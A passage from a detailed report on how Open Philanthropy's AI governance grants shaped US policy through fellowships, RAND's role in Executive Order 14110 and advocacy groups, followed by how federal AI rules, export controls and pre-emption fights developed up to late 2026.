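Other teams at Open Philanthropy had the same problem. Grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff handling them only doubled, so each person was responsible for about three and a half times as much money. When it announced its autumn 2023 hiring round, Open Philanthropy (2023) estimated that it was probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars for lack of staff time. Berger later called the slow hiring a mistake, though he noted that a field with so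 few funders also had few experienced people to recruit.

The hiring round for more than 20 posts was meant to close the gap, and in March 2024 Berger expected it to produce ten to fifteen hires. Open Philanthropy as a whole grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024. According to an Open Philanthropy job advert, the governance team had nine members by early 2025 and aimed to give away more than $150 million a year. It had earlier hoped to give away more than $100 million.

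The table shows these aims and the publicly recorded grants alongside the size of the team. The 2023 figure of four includes only Muehlhauser and the three colleagues he named.

| | October 2023 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People on the team | 4 | 9 |
| Yearly aim | $100m | $150m |
| Aim per person | $25.0m | $16.7m |
| Recorded grants per year | $16.1m | $41.3m |
| Recorded grants per person | $4.0m | $4.6m |

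The second column shows recorded grants from January 2024 to June 2025, converted to a yearly rate. It leaves out grants that Open Philanthropy hadn't published and some research that the team may have funded, so each person probably moved more money than the table shows. Even so, the aims were about four to six times the recorded amounts. Recorded output grew roughly in step with the team, as one would expect if staff time was the main limit.

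### How a small team could end up in Washington

If each investigation takes two months, the middle of the usual range, a person handling one at a time completes six a year. Those six grants would have to average $2.8 million to give away $16.7 million. In practice people can work on several cases at once, but larger grants still reduce the number of investigations needed. If each grant were $200,000, the bottom of the typical range in the programme's later open call, each person would have to complete more than 80 investigations a year to give away the same amount.

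Thirteen organisations received 94% of the money recorded after 2022, and some of the largest grants, including those to RAND and IAPS, left later decisions to the recipient. Grants like these let staff give out a lot of money for each hour of work, though Open Philanthropy didn't give this as its reason for making them.

Familiarity with a political system also saves time. An investigator who knows Washington can ask former officials about a think tank's reputation and judge whether a proposal could pass Congress. In Brussels, the same person would first have to learn how the European institutions share power and whose opinion to trust. Muehlhauser had said in April that he knew much less about politics outside the United States.

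An invented example shows how this could decide where the money goes. Suppose an $8 million grant in Washington takes two months to investigate and does one unit of good per million dollars, while a $1 million grant in Brussels takes three months and does two units per million. The Brussels grant does twice as much good per dollar, but the Washington grant does four units of good per month of investigation, compared with two-thirds of a unit for Brussels. A funder should therefore prefer Brussels if it is short of money and Washington if it is short of time. The rule that fifth-tier grants had to be quick to investigate would also have pushed borderline decisions toward Washington.

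Staffing also explains the timing better than money does. The US share was highest while Muehlhauser was short of colleagues, and it fell as he hired them. The match is loose and covers only a few years, and Britain's growing interest in AI could account for much of the change. But Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had also been slow to fund information security for AI, which includes protecting models from theft, even though it had seen early on that the subject was important. Nobody on the staff had clear responsibility for it. Brussels may have received less funding for the same reason.

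A lack of staff may explain why money went to familiar English-speaking institutions and hardly any went to the EU, but it gives little reason to favor Washington over London. A small team that preferred known institutions would naturally have funded the British group GovAI, which Open Philanthropy had supported since at least 2020, and British groups did receive almost a third of the money.

A shortage of staff needn't have kept the programme out of Brussels either, because Open Philanthropy had other ways to fund work in places it didn't know well. In 2022 and 2023 it ran a $150 million competition to fund grantmakers at other organisations, because it thought it shouldn't have to start a programme for every problem. It could have paid a European foundation to choose AI policy grants in the same way. Its foreign aid team was also funding advocacy in Japan and South Korea, partly by joining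 parliamentary delegations, and had begun to support work in Scandinavia.

Open Philanthropy's hiring decisions are the best evidence that its preference for Washington came before its shortage of staff. In early 2025 it advertised for a policy adviser with a strong record of changing federal policy and good contacts in Washington. Levin was already leading its US policy work, and it was also looking for a director of government relations. The adviser would earn at most about $228,000, less than 2.3% of the $10 million or more they were expected to direct in the first year. Open Philanthropy could easily have afforded an equivalent adviser for Brussels, who would have made European grants quicker to judge. It chose to use the new post for Washington, as it had with the advocacy post in 2023 and would again when it appointed Watney in 2026.

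## What did the grantees do in Washington, and what opposition did they meet?

Open Philanthropy's grantees tried to change federal policy by placing people in government, giving officials research and draft proposals, and lobbying. It's hard to tell how far they succeeded, because politicians seldom say who suggested a clause and grantees have reason to claim credit. The table shows the closest public link between each kind of work and a federal text.

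| Route | Closest link to a federal text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Placing people | A senator who hosted a Horizon fellow introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill on chip exports | Press report; the senator's office didn't comment |
| Supplying analysis | RAND helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI | RAND's own admission, press reports and a critic's letter on a Senate website |
| Advocacy | The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) got its edits into three draft bills | The group's own claim, which names no bills |

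CAIP doesn't appear among Open Philanthropy's recorded grantees. It is in the table because its staff described their lobbying in unusual detail.

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The Horizon Institute gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training and introduces them to government offices and think tanks. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there for a year or two. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the idea came from recruiting for CSET in 2019. Many people with technical knowledge of AI had never worked in policy, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

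According to a job advert from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, more than 80 fellows had found full-time places since 2022, and 35 more were joining in 2026. The hosts included nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Think tanks as different as RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation also took fellows.

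Some of these offices were central to the debate on AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was developing a licensing plan with the Republican Josh Hawley.

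Horizon reports that a large majority of its alumni stay in policy and public service. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge, which advises donors and recommends Horizon, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship by the time of its review had stayed, but considered it too early to judge the effect on careers. TechCongress, an older programme, has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices, and two-thirds of its graduates have moved into public service or nonprofits, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

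The comparison somewhat overstates Horizon's effect because Horizon, according to Zwetsloot, selects people who are willing to live on a public salary, and some of them would probably have entered government without it. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said that Horizon had affected their decision, but nobody has compared them with similar applicants whom Horizon turned down.

Linking a fellow to a particular policy is harder still. Horizon's published profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill.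 Banks's office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

Banks could easily have written the bill anyway, since export controls also appeal to conservatives who worry about China's military. The fellows don't all agree, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. In one of the clearer accounts of a fellow's work, a Senate Commerce Committee aide told Politico that the committee's AI fellow had worked mostly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act and then joined the staff full-time. The account doesn't show that this work changed any policy.

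### RAND and the executive order

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI, to spend as Matheny saw fit. Including that grant, recorded funding for US-based groups rose from $13.8 million in 2022 to $18.6 million in 2023, whereas it fell slightly if the grant is left out. Counting the grant also raises these groups' share of the money since the start of 2023 from 61% to 63%. The timing therefore fits the policy-window explanation better than it does with the published grants alone.

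That month, Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, was circulating a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote in an email on 19 April, two days after Muehlhauser published his twelve ideas, that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He added that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the plan wasn't yet final. Alstott later testified to a Senate panel about catastrophic risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said this and other testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

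RAND had more visible success with the executive branch. In October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 at the end of that month. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised a later Politico report that RAND had played a large part in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements for AI developers.

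A critical letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4, which covers safety and security. The letter also claims that the order includes all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in 2023. It isn't fully independent evidence, because it relies partly on Politico and comes from an opponent of the order. But even by RAND's more modest account, it had a real role, making initial recommendations for some provisions.

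The grant's contribution is less clear. Matheny and Alstott had recently worked for the same White House, so officials might have asked for their advice regardless of who funded RAND. The companies' voluntary commitments in July also suggest that the administration would have included some safety testing anyway. RAND may therefore have affected the details of the order more than the decision to issue it.

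An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation", according to the conservative site Liberty Nation. The researcher objected that RAND had been the first to propose key provisions, instead of helping the administration draft its own. In response to earlier criticism of its funding, RAND said its rules prevent any donor from influencing its findings.

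For the other think tanks, the evidence mostly concerns individuals. Matheny went from running CSET to overseeing technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, also had ties to CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cautions that such ties don't show that CSET or its donors dictated the two men's opinions. Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, argued for licensing, though CNAS takes no institutional positions. There seems to be no public evidence connecting CNAS or the Institute for Progress to a particular clause in a federal law or order.

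### The dispute over research and advocacy

CAIP thought Washington already had more research than it could use. It aimed to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, and its main proposal was a licensing system with independent auditors and emergency powers. CAIP closed after its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced in 2025 that it couldn't get money from its traditional donors and would shut down within 30 days unless other donors funded it.

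Tristan Williams, who worked at CAIP, gave the fullest account of its record in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. CAIP held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, an average of less than one for each of the 535 voting members' offices. Green-Lowe estimated that the average staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, even a short meeting could take up most of that time, but few staffers would remember it a year later.

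Williams claims that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills. The edits included more powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases. The endorsements are easier to check than the edits, but Williams himself concludes that nobody really knows what CAIP achieved.

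His larger complaint is about how funders divide their money, and he estimates that advocacy gets less than 3% of all AI safety funding. Green-Lowe had estimated that AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate, and Williams thinks five is more realistic. He adds that major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, so they may understand research proposals better. Both men wanted money for their own kind of work, and their ratios depend on what counts as advocacy.

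Grants to US groups that lobby or campaign on AI made up roughly 5% of Open Philanthropy's recorded AI governance funding after 2022, although the Action Fund may have paid for more. The AI companies spend much more. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million combined, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

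Williams also gives reasons a funder might have turned CAIP down. CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members early. Several people who knew the funders told him these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. He had also heard that funders worried that weak advocates would use up lawmakers' limited time. Another worry was that a clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan cause or lock in a bad law, whereas useless research usually just wastes money.

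Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have answered CAIP's criticism in public. The nearest thing to a reply is Muehlhauser's point in 2020 about sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether an action will help or harm, which is a reason to spend little on lobbying. But the 2023 advocacy post suggests that staff had become less cautious by then. Williams notes that tax law stops many foundations from funding lobbying groups, but Open Philanthropy could fund them through the Action Fund.

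### What Politico alleged in 2023

Most of Politico's sources wanted stricter rules for the AI that people were already using. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that warnings about human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the extinction worries "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress had so little time for technology that it might act on AI only once.

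RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could discuss both kinds of risk at once. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said it funded many AI policy groups that didn't share its concern about catastrophes. Zwetsloot said Horizon's fellows had worked on issues such as checking AI tools for unfair treatment.

The worst version of the fear, that Congress would stop thinking about present harms, didn't come true. By 2026 members of Congress were considering the GUARD Act, which would make chatbots check users' ages, and Transformer counted 1,346 AI bills in 48 states that year. But nobody can say how many more bills about present harms there would have been if Open Philanthropy had stayed out of Washington. The fear was also more plausible in 2023, when several senators' AI advisers came from one programme.

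Politico's sources also objected to the funder's ties to the companies that Congress might regulate:

- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A year earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's company.
- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Muehlhauser's unpaid seat on Anthropic's board was one of only four in October 2023.
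- Karnofsky, besides being married to Anthropic's president, had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.
- Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023.

Levine denied that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its donors or its grantees. He said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and didn't buy shares. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's role for conflicts. These answers address personal gain, but a conflict remains, because Good Ventures could have more to give away if Anthropic prospered. An unpaid director also has duties to the company, and friendship or marriage can affect judgement without payment.

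The disagreement was sharpest over licensing. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Levine answered that the rules would burden those rich companies, since smaller developers building less dangerous systems wouldn't need a licence.

Both could be right, depending on the smaller company's plans. Suppose a licence costs $50 million and applies only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A start-up with a $20 million model pays nothing, as Levine said. If it grows and wants to train a model just above the $100 million threshold, the licence adds about 50% to its costs. For an established company training a $1 billion model, it adds only 5%. The system therefore makes it harder for small companies to catch up, although it helps those that stay small. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had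 opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners", which is some evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantees weren't simply following the company's wishes.

Several critics objected to the fellowships. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellowships. Levine replied that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still consulting for it.

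Zwetsloot said the fellowship didn't pursue particular policies and that Horizon didn't select people for their beliefs about AI. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the programme to influence specific policy outcomes. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect a particular worldview. This suggests that, at least at first, the fellowship was somewhat more closely connected to the funder's goals than Horizon implied, though the document doesn't show that anyone rejected applicants for their opinions.

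The story soon spread to Fortune, where Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence and treated it as part of Silicon Valley's lobbying. She also reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's grant for the first group of fellows was about $3 million. These figures understate Open Philanthropy's influence, since a fellow inside an office may matter more than a visiting lobbyist, but its network was small by Washington standards.

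### Attacks from the right

Republicans took up the same complaint after Biden signed his order. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. He described the fellowships as a way for large technology companies to write rules against their competitors. Raji had made a similar argument about competition, but used it to argue for regulating present harms.

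In early 2026 Fox News attacked Coefficient Giving for old grants that had nothing to do with AI. The funder had given about $130 million for criminal justice reform, mostly to progressive groups, some of which had campaigned to defund the police. Coefficient Giving replied that it had stopped such grants in 2021. It pointed out that Donald Trump had signed the bipartisan First Step Act while it was funding this work, and that it had also funded the American Conservative Union. That group had received $612,000, or less than 0.5% of the total.

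By September 2026, some of the suspicion had moved to Anthropic. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies were backing organisations that warned about AI.

AI-related super PACs had put $25 million into congressional races by May 2026, according to *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* in Transformer, whose main donor is Coefficient Giving. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, an industry-funded super PAC, favours faster AI development, while Public First, a group that Anthropic backs, supports candidates who want stricter rules.

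Employees of AI companies were also giving directly to candidates, who decide how to spend it. Anthropic's employees had given more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, and OpenAI's more than $300,000. Anthropic's employees gave the most to Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, who led the work on California's SB 53. Leading the Future spent millions against Bores. Employees of Coefficient Giving also donated to both men as private citizens, but both are Democrats, so the donations make it harder for Coefficient Giving to look neutral.

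### Did the funder make AI safety a partisan issue?

Open Philanthropy's visibility gave opponents material to use against it. Cruz could name a billionaire who had paid for the fellows, and Fox News could use grants for police reform to discredit the whole organisation. A funder with no history of supporting progressive causes would have been harder to attack.

Visibility is much less likely to have caused the opposition. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake in these laws, so Leading the Future would have had a reason to oppose the RAISE Act even if Good Ventures had never made a grant. Republicans also had an ordinary partisan reason to attack a Democratic president's executive order. The criticism isn't specific to Open Philanthropy, either. Bores's opponents accused him of serving billionaires because Public First supported him, so another wealthy backer of AI safety would probably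 have faced the same charge.

Less visibility might even have made things worse. Skaggs and Venkatasubramanian complained that the network was hidden, and a secret funder would have given them more to criticize once a reporter found it. The parties are also far from completely divided. Hawley worked with Blumenthal on licensing, and the offices of Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren wrote joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China.

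A more convincing criticism is that Open Philanthropy spent too little on the right before the attacks began. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that Washington lacks people with technical knowledge of AI, "especially on the right". His think tank now runs a fellowship on AI policy for conservatives in Congress and the administration. Open Philanthropy had given the think tank a little under $1 million for AI policy before winding down its support.

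Coefficient Giving's answer is that some conservative groups may need donors other than Good Ventures. That explains why it left a gap, but not why Good Ventures should be so limited. Others are now filling the gap on a larger scale. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that Public First Action began a project in July 2026, three years after the first Insight Forums, to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. Its $15 million budget is more than 15 times what Open Philanthropy is recorded as giving the Foundation for American Innovation for AI policy.

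## What became of federal AI policy?

In December 2026 no federal law required a frontier AI company to test a model, protect it from theft or get a licence before training it. Congress had passed no law broadly regulating AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), and the elections that November came too late to change that. President Biden had required companies to report some of their work to the government, but President Trump ended that requirement less than fifteen months after it began. A small testing office in the Commerce Department lasted, as did the controls on chip exports, which both presidents rewrote several times.

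### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave federal agencies instructions on subjects such as hiring, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. The part that mattered most for frontier AI was a set of reporting requirements for companies. Anyone training a large enough model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security around the model's weights and the results of any safety tests, and anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

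A model was large enough if its training took more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. An Nvidia H100 chip might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate one chip would need about 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and 30,000 chips a little over three months. GPT-4's training took about a fifth of the threshold, according to outside estimates, so the duty would fall mainly on the next generation of models. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mostly on biological sequences, because a smaller model might still help someone design a pathogen.

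Biden based his order on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could direct industry to meet military needs. He used the act's power to demand information from companies, so officials could ask what a company was training and how it had tested the result, but they couldn't refuse permission or require tests.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports. It hadn't finished the rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order the same day. The reporting requirement that RAND had helped draft came from that order, so Trump could remove it without Congress. A statute would have been more lasting, but nobody had the votes to pass one in 2023.

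### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. Its job was to develop tests for advanced models, but it had no power to require companies to provide their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mandate stressing national security and American competitiveness.

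The office survived partly because it cost little and had no power to compel anyone. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, slightly more than the $8.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave CNAS the following year. In 2026 frontier companies were still agreeing to give it models to evaluate before release. An executive order in early June kept this voluntary, as Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, which Open Philanthropy had also funded.

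Companies then proposed giving CAISI more to do. OpenAI published a plan that month that would require the office to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, however, and a company could go ahead if the office missed a deadline. Khan points out that the strength of such a requirement depends on whether CAISI can keep up. She counts roughly five frontier companies. If each released four models a year, a budget of $10 million would allow $500,000 per evaluation, with nothing left for developing the tests. There is also still no agreed way to measure some of the risks OpenAI listed, such as loss of control. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter plan, modelled on aviation safety, that would let the government stop or reverse a release. Neither plan had become law by December.

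### Export controls after 2023

The 2018 export law gave chip controls a firmer legal basis than the reporting duty, and both administrations used it to rewrite the controls. The Commerce Department restricted chips like the H800 in October 2023. In December 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

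Biden's last large step was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which covered sales of advanced chips to the whole world. It put countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy as many chips as they liked, most other countries could buy a limited number, and China and other countries of concern could buy none. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, meaning models whose developers don't publish the weights.

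Trump's officials announced in spring 2025 that they would replace the diffusion rule, and they never enforced it. Under one draft replacement, officials would have asked foreign buyers of 200,000 chips or more to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to achieve AI supremacy and address national security concerns.

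Meanwhile the administration had loosened export controls on China. To carry out Trump's decision on the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for certain chips from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review in January. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company could send China at most half as many of a given chip as it sold for use in the United States, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The Commerce Department had also suspended a rule extending its blacklist to companies owned by listed firms until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

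By 11 May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. These figures come from licensing records that a Republican committee chairman released (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If at least four-fifths of the approved chips were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, the approvals would have exceeded the 660,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments, so the change increased China's supply by much less than the approvals suggest.

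Policy changed direction again on 19 November, when a rule took effect that restricts renting advanced chips as well as buying them. An exporter now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The rule also formally cancelled the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, 22 months after Biden's officials issued it.

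The new rule might not survive a lawsuit. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had long advised that its export rules didn't cover selling computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to give it authority to regulate those sales. The House had passed such a bill, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it wasn't yet law.

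### Congress and the licensing bills

In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for licensing frontier models, but it never came to a vote. Schumer's nine forums led to a roadmap in May 2024 that proposed at least $32 billion a year in AI spending and left the rules to committees. A bill to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis lapsed at the end of that year, as did the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, the federal bill that Berger and Oehlsen later praised.

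Chip bills had more support but did no better for a year. In December 2025 Nvidia, backed by the White House, got the GAIN AI Act removed from the final defence bill. Senator Banks has since said that the company spent $5 million lobbying against the act. If so, Nvidia spent more on one bill than Open Philanthropy gave in its largest published advocacy grant, which was $3 million.

A year later the outcome looked different. Congressional leaders had agreed by 3 December 2026 to put three chip bills into the defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

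- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips one generation beyond the H200 to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported chips, either by location or through inventory checks.
- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines and then impose controls on foreign suppliers. This is close to how Washington dealt with the Dutch and the Japanese after 2022.

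None of the three was law yet, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

### The attempts to override state laws

While Congress passed no federal standard, states wrote their own AI laws, and the largest fight over AI in Washington became whether federal law should pre-empt them. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation was one of many groups that campaigned against the moratorium, and the vote was so lopsided that probably no single group was decisive.

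Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't cancel a state law, so Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws officials judged "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already overrode some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

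Federal pressure may have led states to back down even though the legal theory behind it remained untested. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and xAI. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill on frontier AI died after the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Either state might have backed down anyway, since companies were also lobbying against such laws.

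In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have written existing federal AI programmes into law in exchange for overriding state laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the pre-emption clause. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

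The two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework, send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. In exchange, states could not add their own duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting.

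On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan proposed turning that ceiling into a floor, so that a state law would be overridden only if it was weaker than the federal one. Both versions would override a rule like the one in the Utah bill, which would have given companies 15 days to report an incident. The July version would also override a state rule requiring a report within 24 hours, while Trahan's would leave it in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November.

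Khan warned that under OpenAI's plan, which would also override state laws, Congress could end working state rules years before CAISI had the tests to replace them. A floor reduces that danger because the federal bill would override state rules only where its own were already stricter.

### The White House Accord

Trump's own response was a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which he signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord included the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top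 tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

This resembles the commitments that seven companies made to Biden in July 2023, with two improvements, an outside auditor and deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But the accord sets no penalty for missing those deadlines.

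In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named for the term he had ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The force coordinates agencies but doesn't regulate anyone. It was due to report within 120 days on the risks of AI and the government's role, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

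In late September the US government also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Talks alone don't resolve the doubts Muehlhauser raised in 2023 about proposals for international agreements, but they are a start, and few people expected one from this administration.

### The November 2026 elections

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The new majority promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and the administration's chip licences. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails.

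The result makes a federal law more likely, but passing one would still be difficult. Democrats have 56 senators, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, about 31 and 11 more than Democrats have. Any frontier AI law before 2029 therefore needs either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans. Governors of both parties do agree that Washington should handle national and international risks and that states should keep control of everyday uses, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

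### How the twelve ideas fared

The table scores Muehlhauser's ideas of April 2023 as things stood in early December 2026.

| Idea | Result | Instrument and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on frontier models | Adopted, then reversed | Diffusion rule, January 2025; never enforced, cancelled November 2026 |
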